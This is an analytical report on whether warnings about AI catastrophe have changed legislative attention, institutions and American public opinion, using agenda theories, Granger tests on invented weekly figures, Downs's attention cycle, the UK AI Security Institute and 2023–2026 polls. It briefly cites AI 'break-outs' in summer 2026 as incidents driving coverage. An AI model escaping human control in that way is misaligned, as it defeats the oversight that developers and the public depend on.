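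If AI policy follows this pattern, years of warnings may change nothing, and then one more may set off a large change. The early signs would be a shift in AI's public image, from a source of growth to a source of danger, and interest from committees or governments that had left it alone. Campaigners who fail in one place can also try another, as supporters of AI safety laws did in California. Policy that tightened a little after each warning would be evidence against the theory, as would a major law passed while hardly anyone was paying attention. Nobody can use the theory to predict when the next large change will come.

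### What to count

All four theories depend on official attention, which leaves public records. Records that required more effort from officials are better evidence that an issue has reached the agenda.

| Indicator | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Floor speeches and posts | Attention, at little cost to the member | A few talkative members may produce most of them |
| Bills introduced | Proposals | Members refile old bills and introduce twins in both chambers |
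| Hearings | Committee time, which is scarce | Chairs may have planned them before the warning |
| Witness lists | Whom committees treat as experts | Committees invite eminent people anyway |
| Party platforms | What a party promises voters | The promise may oppose what the warnings asked for |
| New staff and offices | A commitment of money | An office can keep its staff while its purpose changes |

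In July 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, and from Dario Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement. Their testimony is good evidence that people who issued warnings had access to the Senate. It is weaker evidence that the subcommittee invited them because of their warnings, since two of the field's best-known researchers and the head of a leading laboratory were obvious witnesses for any hearing on AI.

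Counts of platform mentions and new offices also need careful reading. The 2024 Republican platform mentioned AI, but it promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on the subject. Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a change of emphasis that a count of offices would have missed. The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced in mid-March 2023, shortly before the pause letter, so the letter may have influenced what the taskforce became but not the decision to create it.

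### Separating catastrophe from other worries

An analyst needs to sort the records by subject to keep hearings on chatbots and children out of the count. The Comparative Agendas Project, which grew out of Baumgartner and Jones's work, is a good model. Its coders read each hearing, law or news story and assign it exactly one topic from a fixed list. The American version of the list has about 20 major headings and more than 200 subtopics. The coders use the same list for every kind of record and every year, so a researcher can compare hearings with newspaper stories, or 1968 with 2018.

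AI does not fit neatly into such a list. A hearing on automation could go under labour, one on data centres under energy, and one on biased hiring software under civil rights. A study of warnings therefore needs a second set of codes for the danger the speaker has in mind. Each passage should get its own code, since a senator may mention jobs and extinction in the same speech.

Coders could apply the catastrophe code only to statements that refer to advanced AI causing mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Keywords alone are not enough, because a member who calls AI an "existential threat" to songwriters is talking about jobs, and "AI safety" may mean protecting teenagers from chatbots. Coders should also note whether the speaker takes the danger seriously or dismisses it, since mockery of "doomers" is a kind of attention that campaigners don't want.

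Two people should code a sample separately. Their overall agreement can be misleading when the subject is rare. Suppose they read 200 passages, both mark the same 10 as catastrophe, and each marks 5 more that the other does not. They agree on 95% of the passages, but on only half of those that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.64, well below the 1 of perfect agreement.

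Researchers can now use language models to do most of the reading. In a related study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the harms reported in news articles according to a published list of AI risks. They first checked whether the model could identify articles that described any effect of AI, by comparing its answers with human labels on 300 articles. It scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

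That is good enough for common subjects, but rare ones are harder. If 200 of 10,000 passages about AI concern catastrophe, a model that finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will return 180 correct passages and 196 wrong ones. The number of wrong ones will also grow whenever Congress talks more about AI, so the chart will show rising concern about catastrophe even if concern has not risen. Someone has to check the flagged passages by hand, in both early and late periods.

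Both the number of catastrophe passages and their share of all AI passages are worth reporting. If the number doubles while the total number of AI passages quadruples, legislators are discussing catastrophe more, but its share of the AI debate has halved.

### Testing which came first

An analyst can use weekly counts to test whether warnings help predict what legislators do next. The table shows invented figures for ten weeks.

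| Week | News stories about AI catastrophe warnings | Statements on AI catastrophe by members of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 22 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 21 | 5 |
| 8 | 11 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 18 | 3 |

The first step is to predict each week's statements from the previous week's statements alone. Legislators who talked about something last week may keep talking about it anyway, and that shouldn't count as an effect of the warnings. The best straight-line formula predicts 5.6 statements for week 3, when there were actually 8. The squared errors for weeks 2 to 10 add up to 26.2.

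Next, the analyst adds the previous week's news stories to the formula:

statements this week = 2.2 − 0.14 × statements last week + 0.27 × stories last week

The prediction for week 3 rises to 8.1, and the total squared error falls from 26.2 to 2.1. Ten extra stories are associated with about three extra statements a week later.

Adding any series reduces the error a little by chance, so the third step is to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. This is called a Granger test. The test statistic here is about 67, and anything above 6 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

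Finally, the analyst reverses the test to see whether statements help predict the next week's stories. The squared error falls only from 319 to 275, which gives a statistic of about 1. In these invented data, the statements follow the stories.

Researchers usually use a vector autoregression, a model with one equation for each series, and estimate the equations together. Each equation predicts its series from the recent values of every series, often over several weeks. Researchers can then work out how an unexpected jump in one series would spread to the others. Before estimating the model, they have to check for trends, because two series that both rise for three years may seem to predict each other even if they are unrelated.

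### Why the order can mislead

A Granger test shows that one series helps predict another's future values, but that can happen in several ways without the first influencing the second. Christmas card sales, for example, help predict Christmas without causing it.

When news stories about AI come before statements in Congress, the most likely explanation is a common cause. Suppose an alarming model came out in week 2 of the example. Reporters would call the usual critics that afternoon, while members of Congress might wait a week for a briefing. The stories would come before the statements even if no member had read them. Adding model releases and incidents to the analysis as further series would help, but an analyst can add only causes that someone has thought of and recorded.

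People also act on what they expect. Campaigners who know the date of a hearing may release a letter the week before, and the letter will seem to have produced the hearing. Or a senator's staff may hear that a letter is coming and prepare a speech to go out first. The senator will then seem to have led, although the letter prompted the speech.

The method also suits steady streams of small events better than rare large ones. A pause letter is published once and may lead to a hearing six months later, which a two-week window would miss. Monthly counts could capture slower responses, but the 45 months from March 2023 to November 2026 are too few to comfortably fit a model with several series and lags.

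### What Schiff found

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, applied this kind of analysis to the American debate about AI from 2017 through 2019. The data were 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three ways of presenting the issue: innovation and the economy, competition with other countries, and ethics. An item could fit more than one.

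The first set of models compared the groups within the same week. A rise of one standard deviation in public posting, a fairly large but ordinary increase, went with 1.5 extra congressional posts, or 22% above the weekly average. The figure was 20% for posts about innovation, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, though the last two were not statistically significant. A similar rise in congressional posting went with only 2% more public posts.

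A vector autoregression with two weekly lags gave similar results. The public's posts accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Schiff found no comparable influence of Congress on the public. Schiff concluded that the public leads policymakers' attention to AI, except when the public talks about ethics.

The contrast between 22% and 2% is weaker evidence of the direction of influence than it looks. Both figures depend on the same overlap between two series within a single week, and they have about the same statistical significance. The percentages probably differ mainly because Congress posted so little about AI that a few extra posts were a large proportional change. The lagged model is better evidence, though its results can depend on which group the researcher allows to move first within a week. Schiff warned that the models left out elections and focusing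 events, and that the results may be only suggestive of causation.

Schiff's study could easily have missed a real public influence on Congress's attention to ethics. The estimated effect was more than half as large as the one for innovation, and there were only about two congressional posts on ethics a week. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half of them, while its share of public posts rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than the volume of public posts probably caused this growth. It could have been researchers, campaign groups or the press, so a study of AI warnings would need to measure them separately from the general public.

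The study can't show what effect warnings of catastrophe had, because it ended more than three years before the pause letter and its ethics category mixed safety with bias, inequality and human rights. Researchers could reuse its design for the years since 2023, with catastrophe as its own category, expert warnings as a separate series, and incidents and model releases included as rival explanations.

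## What is left when public attention fades?

Public attention to a warning usually rises fast and then falls. To find out whether the warning had a lasting effect, an analyst has to wait until attention has fallen, then look at how much remains and at any agencies, rules or budgets officials created near the peak.

### Downs's five stages

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American interest in most major domestic problems rises and falls in a regular sequence, the issue-attention cycle. In his view the sequence owes more to boredom, and to the way news media deal with the public, than to changes in the problem itself. It has five stages:

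1. Pre-problem. The problem exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, or something else, make the public notice, and people believe that their leaders can solve the problem quickly.
3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would be expensive and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit many of them. Smog, for example, comes partly from cars that millions of people like to drive.
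4. Gradual decline. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and some get bored. By then another problem is usually entering its own second stage.
5. Post-problem. Attention settles at a low level, with occasional revivals.

Downs argued that the agencies and programmes governments create while public interest is high "almost always persist", and that a problem gets more attention and effort after going through the cycle than one the public has never noticed. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in 1964 to fight poverty and which was still running programmes in 1972, when poverty was no longer a leading public concern. Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, but Head Start, a preschool programme the office had launched, moved to another department and outlived both.

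Downs thought a problem was prone to the cycle if it broadly met three conditions. First, only a minority of people suffer from it, usually less than 15% of the population. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Interest in the causes of the 1960s riots, for instance, dropped sharply once riots stopped appearing on television every night.

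### Later tests

Downs relied on his own impressions rather than measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counts 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. For 12 areas, Peters and Hogwood could compare this activity with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. Activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven areas, in the following decade in four, and before public concern only in social welfare. Because the comparison is by decade, it can't show which peaked first in the seven areas where both peaked in the same one.

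They also found that activity in five areas was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, as Downs would expect. Housing, which is not among the five, had no lasting increase. It had 16 changes in the 1930s, a peak of 32 in the 1940s, and then 13, 20 and 16 in the next three decades. Much of the later activity in other areas consisted of replacing organisations that the government had set up during the surge. Agencies often survive, but in altered form.

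Legislators' attention shows some signs of the cycle too. In *The Nature of Legislative Representation in Canada, Part 1* (2005), Dyck, Blidook and Soroka examined about 19,000 oral questions in the Canadian House of Commons from 1988 to 1999. They found evidence that attention to an issue jumps sharply and then declines in small steps, as Downs predicts. They also found evidence of the long stability and sudden change that Baumgartner and Jones describe. But Canadian attention to nuclear energy and acid rain between 1977 and 1992 fitted neither pattern well.

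News coverage of climate change is a clearer exception. *Media attention for climate change around the world* compared 27 countries and found that coverage increased in all of them between 1996 and 2010, though by very different amounts. Holt and Barkemeyer (2012), in *Media coverage of sustainable development issues*, also found a clear upward trend in 112 newspapers. Coverage can still rise and fall in cycles within an upward trend, if each burst ends at a higher level than the last.

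People can also pay less attention to an issue without changing their opinions about it. Resources for the Future's *environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of American polls and found that support for environmental protection had lasted, even though pollution had largely disappeared from people's lists of the biggest problems. A drop in public attention to AI would therefore not mean that people had stopped believing the warnings.

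### Does AI catastrophe fit the cycle?

AI catastrophe meets Downs's first two conditions. It would harm everyone, but nobody is suffering from it now, so most people get even fewer daily reminders of it than of poverty or crime. Restricting advanced AI would also hurt the companies that sell it and the people who use it.

It is doubtful that the third condition holds for AI. Companies keep releasing more capable models, and incidents such as the break-outs of summer 2026 give reporters something new to cover. AI is similar in this way to the wars and energy crises that Peters and Hogwood treated as exceptions. Attention to the Second World War, for example, could hardly fade while the war went on. Downs also thought that problems were usually worst before the public noticed them, but AI systems have become much more capable since the first open letters.

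This constant supply of news makes it harder to attribute a lasting effect to the warnings. If journalists write more about AI dangers in 2026 than they did in 2022, the warnings of 2023 may have changed how they see the subject, or there may be more to report. News about AI is also not always about catastrophe, so new products could keep AI on the front pages for years while interest in extinction risk rises and falls as Downs described.

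An analyst can count coverage of AI catastrophe separately from coverage of AI in general, then compare the quiet periods between spikes. If coverage of catastrophe rises from one quiet period to the next, and grows faster than coverage of AI in general, the warnings may have had a lasting effect.

### Separating the spike from the gain

A simple formula can separate the passing part of a spike from the lasting part. It assumes that attention falls towards a new baseline, and that the excess above that baseline halves every h weeks. Then, t weeks after the peak:

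attention = new baseline + (peak − new baseline) × ½^(t/h)

Suppose a topic gets 100 news stories a week before a warning and 1,000 in the peak week, then falls toward a new baseline of 150, with the excess over that baseline halving every two weeks. The excess is 850 stories at the peak and about 53 eight weeks later, when the weekly total is about 203. That is about 103 more than before the warning, but only 50 of those are a lasting increase.

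| Weeks after the peak | Stories a week | Apparent gain over the old baseline | Passing part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 850 |
| 4 | 363 | 263 | 213 |
| 8 | 203 | 103 | 53 |
| 12 | 163 | 63 | 13 |
| 16 | 153 | 53 | 3 |

Measuring the gain at week 4 would overstate the lasting part about fivefold, and at week 8 still twofold. The passing part takes about 15 weeks to fall below 5 stories, a tenth of the lasting gain, or about 30 weeks if its half-life is four weeks. With figures like these, a campaign report written a month after an open letter would mostly describe attention that is about to disappear.

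In practice nobody knows the new baseline in advance. If the decline follows the formula exactly, three equally spaced counts (a, b and c) are enough to work it out:

new baseline = (ac − b²) ÷ (a + c − 2b)

The counts for weeks 0, 4 and 8 give an estimated baseline of about 150, as they should. But the result is sensitive to small errors. If the count for week 8 had been 220 instead of 203, the estimated baseline would be 179, and the lasting gain would seem to be 79 instead of 50. Weekly news counts can easily vary by that much, so it is safer to fit the curve to many weeks of data, or to wait.

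Anyone waiting for attention to fade may see another spike first. The pause letter and the extinction statement were ten weeks apart, so some of the attention that followed the statement may have been left over from the letter.

The warning may not be the only cause of the lasting gain. If stories had already been increasing by 2 a week, they would have reached 132 by week 16 without the warning, so it would account for only about 18 of the lasting gain of 50.

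### Coverage of AI since 2022

News coverage of AI was already rising before the first open letters. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* dated the big increase in online stories to January and February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google announced a rival. The pause letter came out in late March.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. The researchers collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, and used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning. Coverage rose tenfold, though this figure may be somewhat too high because the researchers found the articles through Google,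 which may favour recent ones. Journalists also associated AI more closely with danger after the release, and experts and political leaders became more prominent in the stories.

Successful warnings would produce a shift in focus towards danger. But the second six months included both the pause letter and ChatGPT, and ended a day after the extinction statement. Comparing two six-month blocks cannot separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's. Weekly figures could at least show whether the shift began before the letter, which was dated 22 March.

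In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) counted 293,729 articles in mainstream online media between January 2022 and July 2025 about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. There were fewer than 1,000 a month throughout 2022, and by June 2023 the number had risen twelvefold. They linked peaks in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024 to new models, commercial products and moves towards regulation. By March 2025 coverage had nearly halved. If they measured that fall from June 2023, there were still about six times as many articles a month as in 2022.

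This looks like the later stages of Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which attention declines but stays well above its starting point. But the coverage is poor evidence of attention to catastrophic risk, because positive articles were the largest group throughout and fewer than 30% were negative. Journalists may also have started writing "AI" instead of "generative AI", which would lower the count without any loss of interest.

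The count stops in July 2025, so it can't show how coverage changed between September and November 2026. An analyst could extend it with Media Cloud, the database of online news that Columbia Journalism Review used. The new count should begin before the summer's incidents, so that the analyst doesn't attribute to the September warnings attention that the incidents had already attracted. It should also run well into 2027, because in early December the September warnings were less than 14 weeks old, which is slightly too soon to measure what remains, even if attention has a half-life of two weeks.

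### Signs of a lasting effect

Attention that fades completely may still leave something behind in government. Four kinds of residue are worth looking for:

- Institutes and offices. Their staff, budget and remit need checking every year.
- Reporting duties. Companies have to keep filing reports after journalists lose interest, but only while the rule survives. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 is harder to remove because it is a statute.
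- Budget lines. Money that appears in every budget is better evidence than a single grant that ministers announce during an alarm.
- Standing committees. These normally continue from one legislature to the next, unlike a temporary task force such as the one that Ted Lieu co-chaired.

Any of these is stronger evidence of a lasting effect if officials kept it going while public attention was low. The analyst still has to show that the warnings helped create it.

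### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government's institute for testing advanced AI has already been through one lull in public attention. Ministers announced the taskforce it grew out of before the pause letter, but appointed the chair afterwards, in June 2023. They chose the investor Ian Hogarth, who had warned in the *Financial Times* that April about a race towards "God-like AI". The warning may have helped him get the job, although ministers may also have wanted someone who knew the industry.

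That November, at the time of its AI safety summit, Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into an institute to test advanced models and study their dangers, from misuse to loss of human control. The institute was not a regulator and depended on companies to give it access voluntarily.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the institute. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. They said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Coverage of generative AI was well below its peak by then, but the remit still included the weapons that worried many of the people who issued warnings, and the excluded topics had little to do with extinction. In Peters and Hogwood's terms this was closer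 to a replacement than an abolition, although the renaming could look like a retreat from the concerns of 2023.

The AI Security Institute is now a directorate of the science department. It studies what advanced AI can do, develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, and works with AI developers and other governments. In a recent evaluation, it found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

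The AI Security Institute also has access to senior ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also become security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. On 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day.

In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. This is weaker evidence of persistence than the institute's survival in 2025, because the money came during a new wave of alarm. Still, the earlier decision to create the institute probably made the money easier to approve. Peters and Hogwood point out that once a government runs an organisation for a problem, nobody has to argue again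 that the government should deal with it.

An institute that tests and advises could also make a law less likely, if ministers can point to it when critics ask what they are doing about AI. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. An analyst could check whether ministers are using the institute as a substitute for a law by counting how often they cite it in the parliamentary record when MPs ask for legislation.

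## Have the warnings changed what the public thinks?

Americans were about as worried about AI ending humanity in spring 2026 as they had been in spring 2023, after a dip in between. By September 2026 liberals had become much more worried than in 2023 but conservatives had not, and party politics could explain this difference at least as well as the warnings can. Experiments show that reading a warning raises concern straight away, but it is much less certain that the effect lasts or changes how anyone votes.

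### Asking the same question again

Surveys have to repeat the same question to show a trend, because a change in wording can move the answers by tens of percentage points. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare and that most surveys cover a single point in time.

The polling company YouGov has one of the few series on extinction. It asks Americans how worried they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race". The table combines its 2023 result with figures from YouGov (2025), YouGov (2026) and, for late 2024, a survey with near-identical wording in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

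| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

A typical survey of this kind has about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin on a change between two surveys is about 5.5 points. The rise from March to June 2025 is therefore only just bigger than chance would usually produce, while the nine-point rise from late 2024 to spring 2026 is fairly clear.

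YouGov first asked the question in April 2023, about two weeks after the pause letter, so the series can't show whether the letter alarmed people. It does show that concern fell over the next year and a half, although the extinction statement and many other warnings came out during that time.

The Pew Research Center has a longer series on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38% were more concerned. By the summer of 2023, after both open letters, 52% were. The timing fits an effect of the warnings, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months, and Pew's question covers every worry about AI, from cheating in schools to unemployment. TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026) gives 52% again for June 2026, so there was no net change on this measure over three more years of warnings.

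The worry that has grown recently is about work. In the same June survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also link young adults' rising concern to jobs. Someone who saw only that overall concern about AI had risen might credit the extinction warnings with a change that had more to do with the labour market.

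Other survey series differ on the direction of change. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. In a series from Bentley University and Gallup, attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled (Gallup 2026). The two series measure different things, and an advocate could cite whichever supports their case.

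The spread of AI products could also explain any rise in public concern. In an earlier YouGov survey, 37% of people who never used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. If using AI makes people more worried, concern will rise as more people use it, even without open letters. But this comparison can't establish that using AI causes the worry, since frequent users may also follow AI news more closely.

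### Before and after 8 September

The insiders' warnings began on September 8, 2026. Most of the polls that newspapers quoted that month began after that date, so none of those polls can show on its own that the warnings changed public opinion.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March. These results are compatible, since someone may like a chatbot and still worry about future systems. The 73% figure may reflect a frightening month, but showing that fears about survival had risen would require an earlier poll that asked the same question in the same words.

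Repeated questions in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also show that opinion of AI had worsened before September. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Anyone comparing a poll from 2025 with one from September 2026 would attribute some of this earlier change to the September warnings.

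The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) provides a good baseline for later comparisons. It covers two surveys of about 1,300 people each, in February–March and June–July, that shared many questions. A third survey with the same questions would show how much opinion had changed since the summer, and the first two would show how much it was already changing.

### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

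Answers to YouGov's extinction question show one large change, a rise in concern among liberals. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If each survey included about 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about 10 points, so a 19-point rise is very unlikely to be chance.

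If YouGov finished interviewing before 8 September, the insiders' warnings contributed nothing to the 61%. If it interviewed people afterwards, the warnings may have contributed something, but a comparison with 2023 cannot separate their effect from that of three years of other events.

A rise in concern on only one political side suggests that party cues influenced opinion. A party cue is a signal from politicians about where their side stands, and voters who know little about an issue often follow it. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk. Conservatives who heard the warnings therefore also heard a leader they trust reject them, while his rejection may have made the danger seem more real to liberals, who distrust him.

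An analyst could check this with surveys that ended before September. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes one series begun in October 2024, the National AI Opinion Monitor. The latest survey covered 5,154 adults and ran from 5 July to 1 August 2026. If Democrats had become warier of AI by then and Republicans less wary, the September warnings could not have caused those changes. Earlier warnings alone should have moved both parties in the same direction, so opposite movements would look more like a response to Trump's return to office and his enthusiasm for the industry.

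The warnings may have affected conservatives even though the figure for them stayed flat. Trump's reassurance may have lowered their concern while the warnings raised it by a similar amount. If conservatives had heard only Trump, the figure might have been well below 44%.

The liberal average may also have risen because of a change in who calls themselves liberal. If some people who dislike technology companies began calling themselves liberals after the companies' leaders drew close to Trump, the average would rise without anyone becoming more worried. A panel survey, which interviews the same people each time, could rule this out.

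The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question:

- On YouGov's extinction question in spring 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned. That gap is well within the margin of error, and independents were the least concerned, at 38%.
- In mid-September, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.
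- A week later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
- In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. But only 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 40% of Republicans.

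Democrats and Republicans are fairly close on whether AI is dangerous and whether safety matters more than innovation, but they differ much more when a pollster mentions the president. Clearer Thinking, which runs studies of psychology and decision-making, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Polarisation may therefore be recent, or still confined to some questions.

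As with AI extinction, worry about climate change grew in one party and hardly changed in the other. In 1997 nearly half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Total concern rose, so a campaign that tracked only the national average would have recorded a success. But a law became harder to pass, because it now needed votes from politicians whose supporters were unconvinced.

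Surveys outside the United States could help separate the effect of the warnings from that of American party politics, since Trump's opinions should matter less there. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the September warnings. A rise in worry among British voters of all parties, starting that week, would be better evidence that the warnings changed opinion than a rise among American liberals.

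### How wording changes the answer

Of the many figures available to journalists in September 2026, the most quoted came from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, carried out online by Public First on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which adds up to 63%. By contrast, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) had reported in June that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

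| What people said | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| They are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | March–April 2026 | 45% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| They are concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

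The apparent sharp rise in fear during 2026 mostly reflects differences in the polls' wording. People agree more readily with softer statements, and "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of". In 2023, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, found that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac used similar wording in 2026 and found 73%.

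In a Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53% of Americans feared for humanity, compared with 63% in Politico's poll eleven months later. The two polls used different questions, so this ten-point difference doesn't show a trend either.

"Concerned" is ambiguous. Some people will take it to mean that they think extinction is probable, while others may think it very unlikely but so terrible that it worries them anyway. Asking how likely extinction is avoids this problem, but the answers then depend on the time period. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

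The answer options a poll offers also affect its results. YouGov offers "not sure", and 18% chose it in spring 2026, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer on human survival. If YouGov's unsure respondents had split the same way as everyone else, its 45% would have been about 54%, which would account for roughly a third of the gap between the two polls.

People also give inconsistent answers when a pollster asks about a broader category. In February and March 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% said the same of AI, even though anyone concerned about AI should also be concerned about "a technology". The gap is small enough to be chance, but naming AI may also make people think of a particular danger that the word "technology" does not bring to mind.

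Comparisons with other dangers have the same problem. When YouGov asked about each cause of extinction separately, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 44% said the same of AI. When YouGov (2025) asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three of the most likely causes, 55% picked nuclear war. Limiting the choices makes people rank the dangers, which lowers the percentages even if their fears haven't changed.

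Polls about what to do about AI differed just as much. Politico asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% said companies should slow down, while only 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Politico and Quinnipiac polls were only about two weeks apart, yet a campaign for a pause could use the first to claim 48% support and its opponents could use the second to put support at 30%.

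In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. That is close to Politico's 63%, but the two figures aren't interchangeable, since a person can think AI is moving too fast because of electricity prices or jobs.

Headlines can add claims that the polls don't support. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported on the Politico poll, whose respondents estimated a risk but did not say they were terrified. "Now" also implies a change, which a single poll cannot show. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) similarly presented a risk estimate as fear. Analysts should therefore check the questionnaire to see what respondents were asked.

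### Comparing people interviewed before and after an event

Sometimes a warning appears while a survey is under way. Researchers can then compare people who answered shortly before it with people who answered shortly after. Both groups get the same questions from the same pollster, so wording can't explain a difference in their answers, and they answer days apart instead of years. This is a natural experiment, because whether someone answers before or after the warning is largely a matter of chance.

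*Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (2020), by Jordi Muñoz, Albert Falcó-Gimeno and Enrique Hernández, sets out the two main assumptions behind comparing survey answers from before and after an event. The first is that the day someone answers is unrelated to what they think. The second is that the event is the only thing that differs between the two periods.

The first assumption often fails because some people are easier to reach than others. Suppose 900 people answer before a warning and 600 after it, and 41% of the first group and 48% of the second are concerned. The margin of error on that seven-point difference is about five points, so the change looks real. But suppose liberals make up 25% of the early group and 40% of the late one, and that 60% of liberals and 35% of everyone else were already concerned before the warning. Then 45% of the late group would be concerned even if no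 one had changed their mind. The warning could account for only the remaining three points, which is within the margin of error.

Researchers therefore check whether the two groups are alike in age, education, party and region, and adjust for any differences. They can also run a placebo test, in which they pick a date before the event and check that opinion did not change then too. Or they can look at a question the warning should not affect, such as opinion on abortion. If those answers change as well, the two groups probably differ in some other way.

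The second assumption is a serious problem for September 2026. The resignation on 8 September surprised the public, as the design requires, but within days the heads of the largest AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown. Comparing the week before with the week after would measure the combined effect of these events. Only interviews from the first few days could isolate the effect of the resignation, and few people would have heard of it by then.

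The share of people who had heard about the warning can also be used to estimate its effect on them. If the difference between the groups is three points and 60% of the later group had heard about the warning, the effect on those people was about five points, assuming the rest were unaffected.

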